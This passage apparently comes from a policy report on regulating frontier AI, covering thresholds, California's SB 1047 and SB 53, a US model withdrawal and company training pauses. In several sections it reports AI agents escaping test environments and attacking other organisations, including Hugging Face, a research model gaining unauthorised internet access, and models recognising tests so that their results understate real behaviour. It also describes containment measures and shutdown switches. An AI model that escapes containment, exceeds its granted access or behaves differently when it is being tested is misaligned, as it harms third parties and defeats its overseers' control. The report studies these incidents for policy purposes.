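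A precise condition can measure the wrong thing. Computing power is easy to estimate before training starts but, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, it is a weak guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and used. Test results are closer to what officials care about, but they are available only after the developer has built the model. Models can often recognise a test, so the results may underestimate what they would do in real use. The effect on society is the most relevant measure, but nobody can observe it until after release.

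The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with human judgement. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but regulators can also consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below that threshold.

Someone outside the company must also be able to check whether a model has met the condition. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few seem to have concluded that it did.

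The people who made a commitment may also change it when it starts to matter. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for this is that a careful company can't prevent a danger that another has already released. But it could let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. In May 2025, Anthropic kept its threshold for stronger protections but narrowed the protections themselves. About a week before applying them, it revised its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

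A company may change a threshold to evade it, or because it has learned that the threshold was badly chosen. The change deserves more trust if the company announces it before it has the test results and needs an outsider's approval to make it. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

A **review date** requires someone to reconsider a rule at a fixed time. Under California's SB 53, large developers must update their safety frameworks at least once a year, and the state's technology department must recommend changes to the law every year. Such reviews can easily become a formality because a legislature can ignore the recommendations.

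The reviewers may also examine one side of the question more closely than the other. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed reports from AI committees in 18 American states and found that the committees consistently emphasised benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks briefly and in general terms. An official who relied on these reports would learn little about what could go wrong, although the finding doesn't show that the committees misjudged the balance.

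An **expiry clause** ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This limits the damage from a false alarm, because the rule's supporters must make their case again with whatever evidence has appeared since. But legislators can still keep a bad rule or let a good one lapse. When 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. AI companies have more money for lobbying than most of their critics, so an expiry clause in an AI law may be more likely to end a useful rule than a useless one. Requiring an independent evaluation before the vote would help a little.

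### California: the veto of SB 1047

California has made several decisions about the same risks with different evidence each time, so its record is a good test of these ideas. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits and submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

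Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Casper and colleagues present the veto as an argument that nobody had yet observed the harms the bill was meant to prevent, but this is only partly fair. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His main complaint was that the bill chose models by their size and cost, so it would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous and impose strict rules on large ones even for harmless uses. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

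At the time, the evidence on catastrophic harm consisted mostly of arguments, forecasts and early tests. With his veto, Newsom in effect postponed substantive regulation and funded research to gather more evidence. He asked a group of academics to report on how to regulate advanced AI. On the day of the veto, according to the California Governor's Office (2024), he also signed a law that expanded the state's work on threats AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties.

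### What the expert report counted as evidence

The academics published their report in June 2025. One of its two lead writers was Rishi Bommasani, who had argued the year before that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence-based policy should draw on prediction, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. They argue that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

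The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that a prediction can be enough to act on, but it makes predictions about AI look better supported than they are. Physicists could rely on a well-tested theory of what a nuclear weapon would do, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

The report's history of the internet is more helpful. Researchers were warning about computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of all the machines on the internet within a day. The courts convicted him, but neither the warnings nor the incident led to the structural reform that was needed. The weaknesses remained, and the chance to build security into the network's foundations passed. The warnings also proved right in the report's other two main cases, tobacco and fossil fuels, so an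 official would learn more from a set that included some false alarms.

Bommasani and colleagues also listed what had changed in the months since the veto. Anthropic had strengthened its protections, Google's model had reached its early warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This evidence all came from the companies' own tests, and none of it proved that harm had occurred. The report recommended measures that would generate evidence, such as disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but did not endorse any bill.

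### SB 53 and its first test

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, his office amended it to match the report more closely. The bill mostly regulated process, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. It left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and outside audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists the expert report among the evidence for it.

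Warnings influenced this decision, since no catastrophe had happened in the meantime. But the bill had become weaker while the evidence became stronger, so nobody can tell how much either change mattered. The companies' objections had also shifted. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, according to the SF Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found some provisions thoughtful but feared the precedent for other states. These objections are about who should regulate AI, so more evidence about the danger would not answer them.

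SB 53 also gives companies' if-then commitments some legal force. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses risk thresholds and applies safeguards, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own commitments. A developer may rewrite its framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

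Its first major test was the Hugging Face breach. The law's wording left room for argument about whether OpenAI had to report the breach, but the state has since said it fell below the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Officials and the public learned about the best-documented AI incident of the year because the companies chose to disclose it. That is a serious gap in a law meant to produce evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge what else the law has achieved, because incident reports and assessments of internal risks are exempt from public records requests.

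Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, but it isn't clear the bill would have prevented the breach. OpenAI could stop its agents once it had noticed them, so a compulsory off switch would have changed little. Outside auditors might have noticed that the test was poorly isolated, though an auditor who visited once a year could easily have missed it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by trusting companies to design their own precautions and letting the government check them. It concludes that California still needs better evaluation of AI systems and fuller reports of serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert report and belonged to the writing group for *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. The paper's conclusion would, however, place more demands on the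 company.

### California after the breaches

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. He then ordered state agencies to study several measures from the bill he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the change to public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. A warning from a researcher who resigned from Anthropic also contributed to the decision.

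The resulting proposals, published in November, go much further than SB 53. They include:

- state standards for safety and security, which licensed auditors would check during training as well as after release;
- a deadline of 48 hours for reporting critical safety incidents, instead of 15 days;
- a power for officials to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model;
- a power to limit **recursive self-improvement**, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

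Proposals for shutdown orders followed SB 53, a disclosure law, within 14 months. The reports that the law requires don't seem to have caused the proposals, although the sequence looks like the gradual overreach that critics of process regulation predicted. The state had decided that the most important incident wasn't reportable, and Newsom acted on what the companies had disclosed for other reasons. The breaches would probably have led to similar proposals without SB 53.

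The shutdown power has several of the limits that make a substantive measure easier to justify. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the developer could challenge the order in court. But "a serious risk" of losing control is as vague as the thresholds in companies' frameworks. The power would also apply only when a company refused to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, so it would not have helped in July, when nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack.

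The case for limiting recursive self-improvement rests on weaker evidence, mainly some experts' view that it makes systems more dangerous. The same proposals include a process rule requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Casper and colleagues' reasoning implies that the state should start with disclosure and decide on a limit later. The best objection is that self-improvement might move too quickly for officials to use what they learn. A limit that took effect only when the disclosed figure passed a set level would partly address both the weak evidence and the risk of acting too late.

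The proposals also address who pays the auditors. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. None of this is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any bills they pass.

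### Washington: a voluntary framework and a compulsory withdrawal

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

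The withdrawal came a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so that breach can't have prompted it. It looks more like a response to a warning about what the models could do. Public evidence of that kind existed by April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK's AI Security Institute. That result shows a capability rather than a real attack, and it doesn't establish why the Commerce Department acted.

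The withdrawal was the most restrictive form of substantive regulation, but it lasted only 19 days. A short restriction limits the harm from a mistake and gives officials time to examine a model. The government could act at once because it used powers it already had. The models' return doesn't show whether the danger was real, since a government may lift an order because a developer has fixed a problem or because officials have decided there wasn't one.

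The secrecy is harder to defend. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding details. Developers can't prepare for a threshold they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same one to every company. A published if-then rule could have allowed the same withdrawal without either problem, and officials could still have kept details of any security flaw confidential. The episode also makes it hard to accept the claim in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) that Washington leaves AI companies to police themselves.

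### Responses to the agent breaches

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would pause some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The evidence for this second pause was the company's own record of the failure, which came two months after a much worse one. The pause was therefore a response to an event, though one not known to have hurt anybody. The failure suggests that the changes OpenAI had made since July were not enough.

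In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the changes it made. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The delay in July came from failing to notice the agents, and a faster switch wouldn't have solved that. The continual testing may therefore prove more valuable than the halt system.

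OpenAI could impose the pause faster than any regulator could, and could easily reverse it. But the company also decided when to end it and whether the repairs were good enough. Outsiders could have trusted the restart more easily if OpenAI had agreed in advance what had to be fixed and who would confirm it.

The European Commission has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. It too is responding to events, since the companies had already disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. There is no result yet. An investigation is a suitable next step because the main facts of the Hugging Face breach are established, but the standard of care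 and OpenAI's responsibility are not.

The Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face peaked. The breach began in an internal test, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model once it was on the market but not against the test itself.
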